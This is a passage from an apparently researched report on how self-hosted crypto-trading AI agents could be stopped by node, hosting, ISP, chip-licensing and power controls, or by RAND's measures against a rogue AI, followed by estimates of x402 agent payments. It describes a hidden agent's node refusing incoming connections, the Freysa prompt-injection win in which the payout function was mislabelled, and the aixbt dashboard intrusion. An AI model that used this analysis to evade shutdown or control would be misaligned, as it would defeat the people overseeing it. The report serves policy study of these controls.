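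The stranger can also run a node at home. *Quantifying Ethereum Energy Consumption via Network Mapping* (Costa Hackspacher, Trautwein and colleagues, 2026) lists a minimum of 32 GB of memory and 2 terabytes of storage for an Ethereum node without a validator. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New report maps Ethereum’s climate footprint with new precision* (2026) gives a median power draw of 18 watts for a light home setup, or about 13 kilowatt-hours a month. Anyone who already owns a machine that can run a useful model can afford this.

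A much smaller computer can run a light client, which checks an RPC provider's answers without storing the whole blockchain. Costa Hackspacher and colleagues ran one for six hours on a Raspberry Pi Zero 2W, a circuit board smaller than a credit card. A light client protects an agent from false answers, but the provider can still refuse to reply.

A node also makes its owner easier to find. Ethereum nodes share their software and processor type with each other, and give signs of whether they act as validators. In June 2026 Costa Hackspacher and colleagues collected these details and the internet addresses of 6,934 nodes in two crawls of less than half an hour each. Their crawler missed nodes that accept no incoming connections, so an agent trying to stay hidden would set up its node that way.

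### A network with one operator

Even with a home node, a payment still depends on Coinbase if the stranger takes it on Base. Base is a rollup, meaning it processes transactions itself and records them on Ethereum in batches. Coinbase runs the sequencer, the system that decides which transactions go into Base's blocks.

On 5 August 2025 Base stopped producing blocks for 33 minutes, which also halted deposits and withdrawals. The Block's *Base network says sequencer handoff failure caused 33-minute mainnet outage* (2025) explains that the active sequencer had fallen behind and the automatic switch to another one failed. Blockworks' *Base outage highlights growing pains of a chain with real users* reports that the network's financial applications were not seriously harmed. In a falling market the outage could have been costly, because borrowers would have had no quick way to repay their loans.

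Base had trouble again during the Amazon outage. Pingoru's *Limited network capacity* (2025), a copy of Base's status log, shows that the network had reduced capacity and sent no batches to Ethereum for 87 minutes that morning. In the evening, blocks came at irregular intervals and transactions were slow for about two hours, according to Pingoru's *High RPC latency and transaction inclusion times on Base Mainnet* (2025).

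These were accidents that affected everyone on the network, but a sequencer's operator could also deliberately leave out a single address's transactions. The stranger's agent would then have to use the slow route through Ethereum or persuade its customers to pay on another blockchain. Because x402 relies heavily on Base, Coinbase alone could slow a large part of today's agent payments. An agent that trades directly on Ethereum would be much less affected.

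### Where the validators run

No single company decides the order of transactions on Ethereum or Solana. Many operators run the validators, although a few specialist block builders assemble most of Ethereum's blocks. Hosting companies have some power over these networks too, because many validators run on rented servers.

The Cambridge researchers counted about 8,522 Ethereum nodes in July 2026, with 64 percent in data centres and 36 percent on home hardware. The United States had 31 percent of the nodes, Germany 16, Finland 8 and France 6. Finland's share is probably due more to data centres than to local interest. Four Pillars' *Is Ethereum really a world computer* notes that the German hosting company Hetzner has facilities there. It reports that 6.5 percent of Ethereum's validators are at Hetzner and 5.1 percent at the French company OVH, while the American home internet providers Comcast,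 Verizon and Spectrum together have 10.8 percent.

CryptoSlate's *How today’s AWS glitch took down Coinbase* cited a tracker that placed about 37 percent of Ethereum's nodes on Amazon's cloud in October 2025, while Costa Hackspacher and colleagues found 12.2 percent the following June. The two counts use different methods, so the lower figure doesn't show that nodes left Amazon.

In either case, the October outage was a mild test. Amazon reports that servers already running when the fault began stayed healthy, and that customers mainly had trouble starting new ones. A company that wanted to remove blockchain nodes, however, would shut down the running servers.

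Hetzner did something close to this in November 2022, when it blocked all Solana activity on its machines. The Block's *1,000 Solana validators go offline as Hetzner blocks server access* reports that more than 1,000 validators went offline. Solana kept running even though they held 22 percent of its stake, the money that validators put up as security and that determines how much their votes count.

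Solana needs validators with about two-thirds of the stake to keep confirming blocks, so losing another 11 or 12 percent of the stake would probably have stopped it. Helius' *Measuring Solana's Decentralization*, using 2024 figures, says people often put the number of operators who could together halt the network at 19. Helius thinks the real number is lower, because one operator can run several validators anonymously.

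Ethereum would degrade more slowly. The Block's *Cambridge research puts 31% of Ethereum node activity in the US* (2026) explains that the network would stop finalizing blocks if more than a third of its validators went offline. The remaining validators could still add blocks, but cautious sellers and exchanges would wait before treating payments as final. The protocol would then gradually reduce the missing validators' stake until the rest held the two-thirds of total stake needed to finalize blocks again.

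A few governments acting together could pass these thresholds. *GPoS* (2025) places 27 percent of Ethereum's stake in the United States and 19 percent in the Netherlands. On Solana, the United States has 25 percent and Germany has 15 percent. Each pair holds more than a third of its network's stake. These shares are uncertain, because validators don't publish their locations. *Geographical Centralization Resilience in Ethereum's Block-Building Paradigms* (2025) describes a technique that located more than 15 percent of validators. Over 85 percent of those were in Europe and North America.

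Other networks are similarly concentrated. *Multiple Sides of 36 Coins* (2025) found that the United States and Germany together had more than half of the active internet addresses across the blockchains it measured, and that nine countries had more than 80 percent.

Shutting down validators is a poor way to stop one agent. Each validator handles everyone's transactions, so the agent's payments would continue until the network failed, which would stop everyone else's payments too.

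### What China's mining ban did to Bitcoin

The largest test of a government's power over a blockchain came in June 2021, when China banned Bitcoin mining. Miners do the work for Bitcoin that validators do for Ethereum. Their machines guess repeatedly at the solution to a puzzle, and the miner who solves it adds the next block and earns new bitcoin. The hashrate is the total number of guesses per second, and one exahash is a billion billion guesses.

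According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), Bitcoin's hashrate fell to 57.47 exahashes per second on 27 June. By 21 December it had more than tripled to 193.64, close to its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it reached a record 248.11. Many miners had moved their machines abroad, and the American share of the hashrate rose from 22 percent in June to 38 percent in January.

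Bitcoin kept working throughout. Fewer guesses mean slower blocks, but the network makes the puzzle easier if the previous 2,016 blocks took too long. An agent paying in bitcoin that summer might have waited longer for a payment to go through, but the ban wouldn't have stopped the payment.

Many miners also stayed in China. The country's reported share fell to zero in July and August, then jumped to 22 percent in September. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance doubts that anyone could have built so much hidden capacity in a month. It thinks many miners had kept working and hidden their location with foreign proxy services, then became confident enough to use local ones. Some ran small, scattered sites on off-grid electricity. The fall in the worldwide hashrate was still real, because hiding a machine's location doesn't change the total.

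These miners should have been easier to catch than the stranger's agent. A typical mining machine of the time was loud and drew about three kilowatts around the clock. Hegghammer's two graphics cards are rated at 350 watts each and use much less when the model is idle.

The ban is weaker evidence about what would happen if many countries acted together. Miners had somewhere to move and a strong reason to do so, because each machine still earned money. Hetzner's former customers could likewise rent servers elsewhere. Neither case shows what validators would do if every large hosting company refused them, or if the United States and the European Union banned them at the same time.

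### Domain names and internet connections

People usually reach a website by its domain name, which their computer looks up in the domain name system (DNS) to get a numeric address. A registrar can suspend the name of the stranger's translation service without affecting anyone else's. Customers who rely on the name then can't find the service even though it still works, as happened with the blank DNS entry at Amazon. The stranger can register another name or give regular customers the numeric address, and agents that meet through Nostr or libp2p don't need a domain name for the service itself.

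Cutting off the stranger's internet connection is harder to get around, although a mobile phone or satellite dish could bring the agent back online within minutes.

The provider would first need to know which household to disconnect. Most internet traffic is encrypted, so the provider can't read an agent's messages. Hu and Rong consider it infeasible for network operators to judge traffic by its content, given its volume and encryption. But the provider can see which IP addresses a household contacts, when, and how much data it sends, and it can often see domain names too.

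An agent that constantly sends requests to a model company would produce a recognisable pattern of traffic. A self-hosted agent sends no such requests, so its internet provider sees only its other online activity, such as searching websites, connecting to relays and submitting payments. A person with a crypto wallet and a few automatic programs might produce much the same traffic. If the agent sends everything through a virtual private network (VPN), the provider sees only an encrypted connection to the VPN company, as it does for many people who work from home.

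A provider could look for suspicious patterns, such as payments at regular intervals through the night, but it would make many mistakes. Suppose a hundred of its million customers run trading agents, and its test detects 95 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. The test would flag 95 customers with agents and 9,999 without. If the provider disconnected everyone flagged, fewer than one in a hundred of the disconnected customers would have an agent.

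An internet provider is unlikely to find many self-hosted agents by watching traffic, but it can trace one much more easily if someone else has found the agent's IP address. If a seller, a relay or a crawl of blockchain nodes reveals that address, the provider can look up which customer had it at the time. A court could then order the provider to disconnect only that household.

Without such a lead, a government can cut off a whole region's internet. Kazakhstan, which had become a major centre for Bitcoin miners leaving China, shut down its internet for a week in January 2022 during widespread protests. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance says the shutdown and earlier power cuts forced these miners to suspend work. The country's hashrate for January was only 9 percent below its October peak. The shutdown affected miners whom nobody had identified, but it also cut off the whole population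 of about 19 million, and miners could resume once it ended.

### Chips and electricity

The Center for a New American Security's proposal for chips that run only with a valid licence would allow direct control of self-hosted machines. In one possible version, each chip would contain a key to verify licences, which would expire after a set time. A regulator could then disable a chip by refusing to renew its licence, even if the chip was in a private house and its owner objected.

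The licence period would determine how quickly this works. With a 30-day licence, an agent could keep trading for up to a month after the regulator decided to stop it. A one-hour licence would be fast enough for some financial crises, but an outage like Amazon's at the renewal service could then stop every chip within an hour.

The regulator would also need to know which chip an agent was using. In a data centre, the same chip may serve many customers, so disabling it would interrupt their work too.

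The proposal's main weakness is that it can't control hardware already sold. Existing chips don't have the necessary lock, and an owner who wants to keep an agent running has no reason to install an update that adds one. Hegghammer's second-hand graphics cards would run the same model regardless of any later rule.

If every new AI chip needed a licence, the new chips would soon have more computing power than the old ones. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the capacity of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that growth had been steady and continued, chips sold in the first nine months of the requirement would match the capacity of all those sold before, and after three years the older chips would make up only about 6 percent of the total (1 ÷ 2.5³).

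That would matter for agents that need the newest models. It would matter less for translation, because the older chips could keep doing that work until they wore out. The proposal is also aimed at advanced AI chips, so it might not cover new gaming cards or desktop computers, which many self-hosted agents would use.

Old and new chips both need electricity. A power company can disconnect a building, but like an internet provider, it would have trouble identifying the right one, because two busy graphics cards draw only about as much power as a small electric heater. The stranger could also install a home battery. If the whole machine uses 800 watts, a battery storing 13 kilowatt-hours would run it for about 16 hours, which is longer than many market panics last. A blackout across the whole district would be more effective, because it might also stop the equipment that carries the stranger's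 internet connection.

### Shutting down everything at once

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, examines what the United States could do if an AI spread around the world and threatened human survival or the continuity of government. He considers three measures that one country might be able to take quickly and on its own, and finds none of them dependable. He leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, which would suit most misbehaving agents better.

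**A global internet shutdown.** Internet traffic crosses many networks, which exchange information about the destinations they can reach. If the largest networks all withdrew this information at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But to cause this, the United States would have to control nearly all the companies that run these networks at the same time, and many are abroad. Automatic safeguards might also reverse the changes.

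Attacking DNS looks more practical. Twelve organisations run the root servers at the top of the system, and nine of them are headquartered in the United States. But many computers keep copies of recent answers, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. An AI could also store numeric addresses and avoid DNS.

Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still. It has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks meet, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain.

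A nuclear weapon exploded high above the ground produces an **electromagnetic pulse** that can create damaging voltages in electronics. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Even then, many computers might survive. A windowless metal-sided building weakens the pulse tenfold, and nobody can be sure how modern equipment would respond without testing it. The explosions could destroy power grids that people need, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

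One measure against a rogue AI is to build other AI programs to fight it. One kind would copy itself onto computers and use up their capacity, leaving less for the rogue AI. Another would hunt down the rogue AI and delete it. Vermeer considers these tools more promising than the other two measures, but they are highly speculative. A program strong enough to defeat the rogue AI might be hard to control, and restrictions that kept it safe might make it too weak to win.

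People who rehearsed a similar crisis were also pessimistic. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which participants acted as a committee of senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue agents. Many thought existing capabilities would be inadequate. They also disagreed on how to respond, depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI acting alone. These were opinions about an imagined attack, but the culprit would be hard to identify in a real one too.

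Vermeer objects that an internet shutdown would only contain an AI, which could survive on offline machines. Stopping trade is easier than the task he set, because a trading agent that can't reach the blockchain can't sell anything. Containment would therefore be enough to end its part in a cascade. But the same shutdown would keep buyers out of the market and prevent borrowers from repaying their loans, many of which might still be due when the connection returned.

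## How much agents pay each other today

Measures as drastic as a global shutdown would be hard to justify by the amount of trade agents carry today. AI agents probably spend a few thousand dollars a day through x402, the payment protocol with the fullest public record, and self-hosted agents might account for about $200 of that. Both figures are rough. Published monthly totals range from a few thousand dollars to $2.6 billion, mainly because analysts count different things.

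### Who was paying whom

Ling and colleagues made the most thorough count of x402 payments. These payments look like any other signed USDC transfer on the blockchain, so the researchers counted only transfers submitted by a known facilitator. They combined two public lists to find 30 facilitators, which used 129 addresses on Base.

In the 280 days from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026, these facilitators settled 136.7 million payments on Base, worth $44.1 million. On Solana, where the records are less specific, a looser test found at most 49.5 million more payments, worth $9.0 million.

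Ling and colleagues then looked for wash trading, in which someone trades with themselves to make a market look busy. The usual signs are identical amounts and activity at all hours, but a genuine agent that buys the same data every minute shows both. The researchers therefore checked whether the money reached anyone else, by tracing where payers' money had come from and where sellers sent it afterwards. They then sorted the payments on Base into three groups.

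| Group | What the blockchain shows | Share of payments | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet paid itself, or the money never left a closed group of wallets | 21.20% | $23.86 million |
| Internal | Payer and seller belong to the same group of linked wallets | 63.78% | $7.42 million |
| Unattributed | No link between payer and seller | 15.02% | $12.84 million |

Three wallets made 27.1 million of the fictitious payments by paying themselves. All three stopped within the same two seconds on 28 November 2025.

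The largest internal group belonged to a seller called lnpay. One funder supplied money to 337 wallets, which made 31.6 million payments to lnpay. The seller received $415,765 and sent $408,848 of it back to the funder. Ling and colleagues don't call these payments fake, because a company that manages wallets for many customers' agents could produce a similar pattern, and the payments might be for real work. But the payments can't be counted as 31.6 million purchases by independent customers.

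The evidence that some of the groups are internal is weaker than it is for lnpay, because their wallets share only a source of money. If all of those wallets belonged to independent customers, fictitious and internal payments together would fall from 85 to 72 percent of the total.

### Between $187,861 and $20.26 million

Genuine trade on Base was worth at most $20.26 million, the total left after removing only the fictitious payments. It could have reached that amount only if a real customer was behind every internal payment. Removing the internal payments as well lowers the maximum to $12.84 million.

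The lower figure, $187,861, is the part of the unattributed money that went to sellers listed in the Bazaar, Coinbase's catalogue of paid services. The rest went to addresses the researchers couldn't identify, which might be private services or ordinary wallets. Even the lower figure could include fake payments, because an operator who funds each wallet separately would leave no link between them.

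The true figure is probably well below the maximum. The Bazaar's 25,163 listings on Base led to only 811 payment addresses, of which 249 had ever earned $10. Ling and colleagues had seven people judge a sample of payers, then trained statistical models on the 438 clear cases. The models classed 88 percent of the unattributed payers as behaving like manufactured ones. That figure is a share of payers, so it is weak evidence about the share of money involved, and the judges may have mistaken regular, repetitive agents for fakes.

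There are also signs of real demand. Customers of advertised services were much more active at some hours than others, while the fictitious payers kept almost the same pace around the clock. At least part of the trade therefore seems to follow people's working hours.

### Why a payment count is easy to inflate

Signing an x402 payment is free for the buyer, and the facilitator pays the network fee. An operator who controls both buyer and seller also gets the money back. In lnpay's case, the funder was $6,917 short after 31.6 million payments, or about one cent per 45. Such operators have a reason to pay themselves, because public rankings list services by the number of payments they receive, and promoters of some crypto tokens point to x402 traffic.

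On 1 January 2026, Coinbase began charging a fee for each payment, and the daily number of payments then had its largest lasting fall. The fee may not be the only cause, since several large groups of wallets wound down in the same weeks.

Artemis, a company that analyses blockchain data, filters out wash trades with rules it keeps secret so that operators can't design around them. According to Four Pillars (2026), the share of payments it flagged had dropped from around 90 percent to the 20s by early 2026. This made the market look healthier, but much of the traffic that passed the filter in late January was odd and came from Polygon, another blockchain. Four Pillars found that 30 new wallets had made 92 percent of the payments there. Nearly every payment was for exactly one cent and went to the same address, and each wallet made between 3,771 and 3,860 a day.

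The address belongs to AISA, a platform that sells data from X and similar sites to agents. Four Pillars thinks blockchain data alone can't show whether the 30 wallets were a large test by a real customer or an attempt to inflate the count. The page that Ling and colleagues cite for lnpay is titled "AIsa Payment Gateway", so the same business may be behind both patterns.

### Telling agents from scripts

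A payment can be genuine without coming from an AI agent, since any programmer can write a short script that pays for data every hour. Hodge, at TRM Labs, tried to separate the two. Hodge started with the $52.7 million that known facilitators settled on Base, Solana and Polygon between May 2025 and September 2026, then removed payments from an address to itself, bulk payments from one or two payers, and payments to sellers with fewer than ten buyers. That left $25.62 million.

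Hodge then applied two tests. The permissive one accepts payers whose payments average less than a dollar and vary in amount, on the theory that an agent's purchases vary while a script repeats the same one. These payers accounted for 7.5 percent of the screened money, or $1.92 million. The strict test also requires that the pattern last for months and that the payer either appear in the ERC-8004 registry or have paid more than one seller. Payers who passed it accounted for only 0.6 percent of the screened money, or about $154,000.

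Over sixteen months, that averages about $120,000 a month on the permissive test and $9,600 on the strict one. Hodge says agents moved roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month in 2026, which is consistent with only the strict figure.

Both tests would reject the bookseller's agent, which pays one translator ten cents at a time. Hodge acknowledges that such single-purpose agents may be common. The one-dollar limit probably matters more. Roy, in *Coinbase’s x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base*, cites a finding by the analytics company Chainalysis that payments above $1 made up 95 percent of the money. Hodge's estimate would leave out an agent that regularly makes larger purchases, along with the people and businesses the limit is meant to exclude. The tests can also wrongly count a script as an agent if it buys at changing prices.

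### How the total reaches $2.6 billion

Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) gives by far the largest figure, $2.6 billion for August 2026. Bitquery, a blockchain data company, counted every signed USDC transfer on five networks, whoever had submitted it. A single contract that moves USDC between blockchains received 88 percent of the money. One of its customers sent $10 million in a single payment, more than five times the sixteen-month total for agents under Hodge's permissive test. Without that contract the total is $317 million, which still includes shop checkouts and deposits at a trading venue.

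Bitquery used price and destination to identify payments that agents might have made, and found that two streams accounted for 83 percent of them. In one, a wallet on Base had bought from the same seller about three times a second for 52 days. The other was the one-cent payments to AISA's address on Polygon, which had reached 5.7 million a month. Without these two streams, about 2.2 million payments a month remained.

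Bitquery doesn't give a value for those 2.2 million, but at a cent each they would come to $22,000 a month. It reports that agents on Base and Polygon moved a combined $57,000 or so, but the one-cent payments on Polygon alone add up to that much. At seven-tenths of a cent per purchase, the wallet on Base would have spent about another $55,000 in August.

Visa and Artemis put total x402 volume between May 2025 and 21 April 2026 at $15.0 million, after removing wash trades and tests. This was spread over 109.6 million payments, an average of about 14 cents each. The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M* gives a later total of $19 million and reports that about 4,000 wallets accounted for 90 percent of the spending. Artemis's filter isn't designed to distinguish agents from scripts, so its totals are best compared with Hodge's $25.62 million.

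Even figures for the same month can differ widely. In *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, Levine writes that Bloomberg used data from the protocol's own website to report $24 million for a 30-day period. Blockchain records for that period showed about $3 million, which Artemis's filter reduced to $1.6 million.

### More payments, less money

The long-run averages all include the boom of late 2025, and agents' spending has fallen since. *Is there an agentic payments bubble?* (Adams, 2026) reports that by September 2026, x402's dollar volume was down 93 percent for the year. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* reports that Artemis's filtered figure fell 77 percent from its November 2025 peak of $5.15 million, which would leave about $1.2 million.

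The number of payments, by contrast, has risen. Cryptopolitan (2026) counted 8.7 million in the week of 17 August, up from under a million in March, but they were worth only $367,950 in total. The two pairings that Bitquery found would account for about 3 million of those payments if the count includes both. Jin and colleagues found 11.64 million payments on Base in the 30 days to early August, from 16,892 buyers. Ling and colleagues had counted 175,234 payers there in October 2025.

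Chainalysis is more optimistic in an October 2026 report, which Grigera Naón (2026) describes in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*. It counted more than 138 million payments on Base by the third quarter. About 90 percent of active wallets received more money within 30 days, up from 71 percent a year earlier, which suggests that developers are paying for continuing work. But an operator who cycles money through a group of wallets also refills them. The total is also hard to reconcile with the academic counts. Ling and colleagues had already counted 136.7 million payments by 23 June, and adding the one month that Jin and colleagues counted would bring that to more than 148 million, so Chainalysis must be counting payments differently.

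The table converts the main figures to dollars per day.

| What it counts | Period | Dollars per day |
|---|---|---|
| Bitquery: all signed USDC payments on five networks | August 2026 | $84 million |
| The same, without the contract that moves USDC between blockchains | August 2026 | $10 million |
| Ling and colleagues: all payments through known facilitators on Base | September 2025 to June 2026 | $158,000 |
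| The same, without fictitious payments | September 2025 to June 2026 | $72,000 |
| Hodge: screened commerce | May 2025 to September 2026 | $53,000 |
| Cryptopolitan: all x402 payments | One week in August 2026 | $53,000 |
| Visa and Artemis: filtered payments | May 2025 to April 2026 | $43,000 |
| Jin and colleagues: all payments through known facilitators on Base | 30 days to August 2026 | $21,000 |
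| Hodge: permissive test for agents | May 2025 to September 2026 | $4,000 |
| Ling and colleagues: unattributed money reaching listed services | September 2025 to June 2026 | $670 |
| Hodge: monthly estimate for agents | 2026 | $160 to $360 |

Hodge's permissive figure of about $4,000 a day is the best single estimate for agents. Unlike most of the others, it is meant to exclude scripts, and it doesn't require the months of activity that the strict test does. It could easily be several times too low because of the one-dollar limit. It is unlikely to be a hundred times too low, because the true figure would then be more than twice the total Ling and colleagues counted on Base, including wash trades.

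For comparison, EMARKETER's *Visa debuts agentic payment infrastructure as card rails evolve to maintain dominance* forecasts $6.985 trillion a year in US payments on Visa's network. That is about $19 billion a day, or $4,000 about every fiftieth of a second.

Much of that $4,000 goes to ordinary companies rather than other agents. Levine's examples of what agents buy include web scraping (automatically copying web pages) from Firecrawl and image generation from Freepik, both of which also take cards. The share that is trade between two agents, like the bookseller's and the stranger's, is unknown.

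### The self-hosted part

No payment record shows where a model runs, so any estimate for self-hosted agents has to multiply agent payments by an assumed share:

self-hosted trade = agent payments × share made by self-hosted agents

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent payments per day | $160 | $4,000 | $53,000 |
| Self-hosted share | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Self-hosted trade per day | $1.60 | $200 | $10,600 |

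The low case starts from the bottom of Hodge's monthly range, and the middle case starts from the result of the permissive test. The high case assumes that every payment in the week Cryptopolitan reported was genuine and that every payer was an agent, which is certainly too generous.

The shares are guesses, because the scan of exposed machines showed that many thousands of people run open models on their own hardware but not whether any of those models spend money. Two things suggest a low share. Renting is usually cheaper and gives an agent a stronger model. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) also reports that the largest category of purchases in Chainalysis's data is the use of AI models. An agent that buys this is renting a model for at least part of its work, although a self-hosted agent might occasionally pay to use a stronger one.

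The share could also be higher than 5 percent, because people who give an agent a crypto wallet may care more than most about independence from companies. The result scales with the share, so at 50 percent the middle case would be $2,000 a day.

In the middle case, the world's self-hosted agents would together spend enough each day to have a hundred catalogues like the bookseller's translated. Five percent of the 2.2 million monthly payments remaining in Bitquery's count would be about 3,500 transactions a day.

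The remainder would be smaller still, because self-hosted agents that use x402 mostly pay through facilitators and in USDC. Only 0.4 percent of the money in Hodge's data was in any other token. If Circle froze these agents' addresses and they didn't switch to another currency, at most 80 cents of the $200 would be left. That figure reflects how agents pay today, and more could be left if their operators had prepared to switch.

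### Trade that leaves no record

These counts cover only a few blockchains. *AI Agents Made 8 Million Payments on the XRP Ledger* (Daodu, 2026) reports 8 million x402 payments in one month on a network none of the main studies includes. At a cent each, they would add about $2,600 a day, though the number alone doesn't show how many were genuine. Visa reports that MPP, the rival protocol from Stripe and Tempo, settled about $25,000 in its first few weeks.

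Agents also book flights and order goods for people, usually paying by card. This trade may be much larger than what agents pay each other, but card companies can refuse the payments, so it doesn't count as commerce beyond commercial control.

Payments over Lightning or in Monero are a more serious gap because neither leaves a public record of who paid how much. An operator who wants to avoid every company has the best reason to use them, so self-hosted agents probably make up a larger share of this hidden trade than of x402. Two owners who know each other could also let their agents keep a running balance and settle it by bank transfer each month, or exchange services instead of paying.

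This hidden trade could plausibly be several times larger than the visible part, but it would have to be about 250 times larger to bring agents' spending to even $1 million a day. Agents and simpler bots that trade tokens could reach that amount far more easily, and none of these counts include their trades because they don't use x402.

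## Agents with crypto wallets in the 2024–2025 token boom

The first AI agents to become famous for having money appeared in 2024, mostly as accounts that posted on social media. People bought crypto tokens associated with the agents, which did not earn their money by selling services. By January 2025, one such project's tokens were worth $2.7 billion in total. Promoters described the agents as autonomous, so the boom is a useful test of how independent an agent with its own wallet was. Its independence depended on who held the wallet's keys, where the model ran, who else could post or make payments on the agent's behalf, what it earned and what would have stopped it.

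### Truth Terminal and the GOAT token

Truth Terminal is an account on X that began posting in June 2024. Its creator, the researcher Andy Ayrey, further trained Llama 70b, an open-weight model, on about 500 megabytes of text. Ayrey also chose much of what it produced. He explained in an interview with Agnew, *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, that he selects among branches of the model's text and steers it towards the novel ones.

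On 9 July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin to a wallet address the account had posted. The Daily Dot reported that the bot had asked for a better processor, money for training and $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security", but found it unclear whether the bot used the wallet. Somebody soon moved most of the bitcoin through a series of other wallets. In a later post quoted by the crypto encyclopedia IQ.wiki, Ayrey wrote that the wallet "is managed by me" and would pass to a legal entity.

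In October an anonymous developer created GOAT, a memecoin (a token based on a joke) inspired by Truth Terminal's posts. The bot's account endorsed it and the price rose sharply. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal*, put the value of all GOAT tokens at $300 million by 22 October, and Hu and Rong give a later peak of $1 billion. *So this went viral yesterday*, a newsletter post, reports that when all GOAT tokens were worth $150 million, the bot's wallet held about $300,000 of them, or 0.2%. The holding was later worth more than $1 million.

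Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* reports that Ayrey called Truth Terminal only semi-autonomous and said that neither he nor the bot had created GOAT. Protos adds that Ayrey could change the bot's code or shut it down at any moment, and that Andreessen knew he was giving the money to a person. Because it draws on Ayrey's admissions, this account is more convincing than Hu and Rong's, which presents Truth Terminal as an agent that secured the money independently.

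### ai16z and Virtuals

Other developers turned the idea into kits for building agents. The project ai16z, named as a play on Andreessen's firm a16z, launched in October 2024 as a DAO, a group that pools money and governs it partly through smart contracts. Its main product was a trading agent built on Eliza, an open-source framework. In January 2025 the project renamed itself ElizaOS to avoid confusion with the firm.

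When an Eliza agent receives a message, the software first adds information such as wallet balances and prices to the model's instructions. The model then chooses an action, and a final step updates the agent's memory. Swapping tokens requires an optional plugin, so many Eliza agents can't trade. The operator chooses which model the agent uses.

In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) examined the finances of ai16z and similar projects. Two of the three work at Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm, but their findings are unfavorable to the industry. They put the peak value of ai16z's token at $2.717 billion, on 9 January 2025. They could follow the project's trades on the blockchain but couldn't tell whether the agent had made them or a person had signed them. Eliza's developers told them that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight.

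Virtuals Protocol, on Base, lets people launch an agent together with a token for it. One of its best-known early agents was Luna, an animated singer that livestreamed on TikTok and could tip its followers in its own token. More than 17,000 agents had launched on Virtuals by September 2025. Each agent's wallet is attached to a separate, unique token, and whoever holds that token controls the wallet. A person could therefore control the wallet in Luna's name. The Virtuals team told Yu and colleagues that most agents on the platform were basic connections to other software, with "not a ton that are advanced execution level".

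### aixbt and its control panel

aixbt, another agent with a token on Virtuals, posts market commentary on X. On 18 March 2025 it lost more than 55 ether. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* describes how an intruder reportedly got into the agent's dashboard at two in the morning, UTC, and queued two fraudulent prompts. The agent then sent the money, worth about $106,200. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) reports that the team paused the dashboard and moved the agent's keys.

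The theft showed that people still had a lot of control over aixbt. Anyone with access to the dashboard could make it send money. Its team could shut down the dashboard and move the keys, so a court that wanted to stop aixbt would only have needed to find the team.

### Freysa's prize

Freysa, which opened on 22 November 2024, was a game in which players tried to talk an agent into giving them its money. Anyone could read Freysa's code and instructions. Willison (2024), in *0xfreysa/agent*, calls it a prompt injection challenge with a financial incentive. Prompt injection means tricking a model with text that it treats as instructions.

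The first message to Freysa cost $10, and each message raised the price of the next by 0.78 percent. The game added 70 percent of the fees to the prize. By the end, 195 people had sent 482 messages and the price had reached $444.36. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge*, the winner convinced Freysa that approveTransfer, the function for paying out the prize, was for accepting incoming money, and then offered a $100 donation. Freysa called the function and paid the winner $47,316.05.

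Freysa is better evidence than Truth Terminal that a model's output can move a substantial sum. It also shows the risk of letting a model do so, since the winner needed only to give it a false explanation of one function to get the money.

### An account its developers couldn't use

The developers of tee_hee_he wanted to avoid the doubt about who wrote Truth Terminal's posts. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* points out that if a developer has the password to an agent's account, nobody else can tell who writes its posts, and nobody can check a developer's promise to forget the password. The agent, launched on 29 October 2024, therefore kept its passwords and its Ethereum key inside a TEE, a sealed area of a processor.

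Securing the wallet was easy, but the X account took several steps:

1. The developers gave the program the password to an email account that had no recovery options, and the program changed it.
2. The program logged in to X, changed that password too and linked the account to the email address it now controlled.
3. It removed any phone number and connected apps, and logged out every other device.
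4. It then obtained an access token from X and began posting every 30 minutes.

The chip's signed report named the account, so outsiders could check which program had taken it over. After seven days the program released the credentials to an administrator.

Even during that week, the agent depended on a model that ran elsewhere. It sent requests through OpenRouter, which the developers relied on to handle them faithfully. They also acknowledged that they could shut down the one machine that ran the agent.

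Speculators still found a way to bet on it. Phala's *truth of AI Agent* reports that 34 minutes after the developers announced the agent, somebody launched a token called TEE. The token's value reached $45 million, although neither the agent nor its developers were connected to it.

### What each agent depended on

"Unclear" in the table means that public accounts don't settle the question.

| Agent | Who held the keys | Where the model ran | Who else could post or pay | What it earned | What would have stopped it |
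|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal | Ayrey | Unclear, though the model had open weights | Ayrey | A $50,000 grant and tokens once worth over $1 million | Ayrey or, for its posts, X |
| ai16z's trading agent | Unclear | Unclear; the operator chose the model | Possibly the project team | Trading profit unclear; its treasury peaked at $23.0 million | The project team |
| Luna | Whoever held the token attached to its wallet | Unclear | Probably its creators | Unclear | Its creators or, for its livestreams, TikTok |
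| aixbt | Its team | Unclear | Anyone with access to the dashboard | Unclear | Its team or, for its posts, X |
| Freysa | Unclear | Unclear | Any player who could persuade it | A share of the message fees, which it paid out as the prize | Probably its developers |
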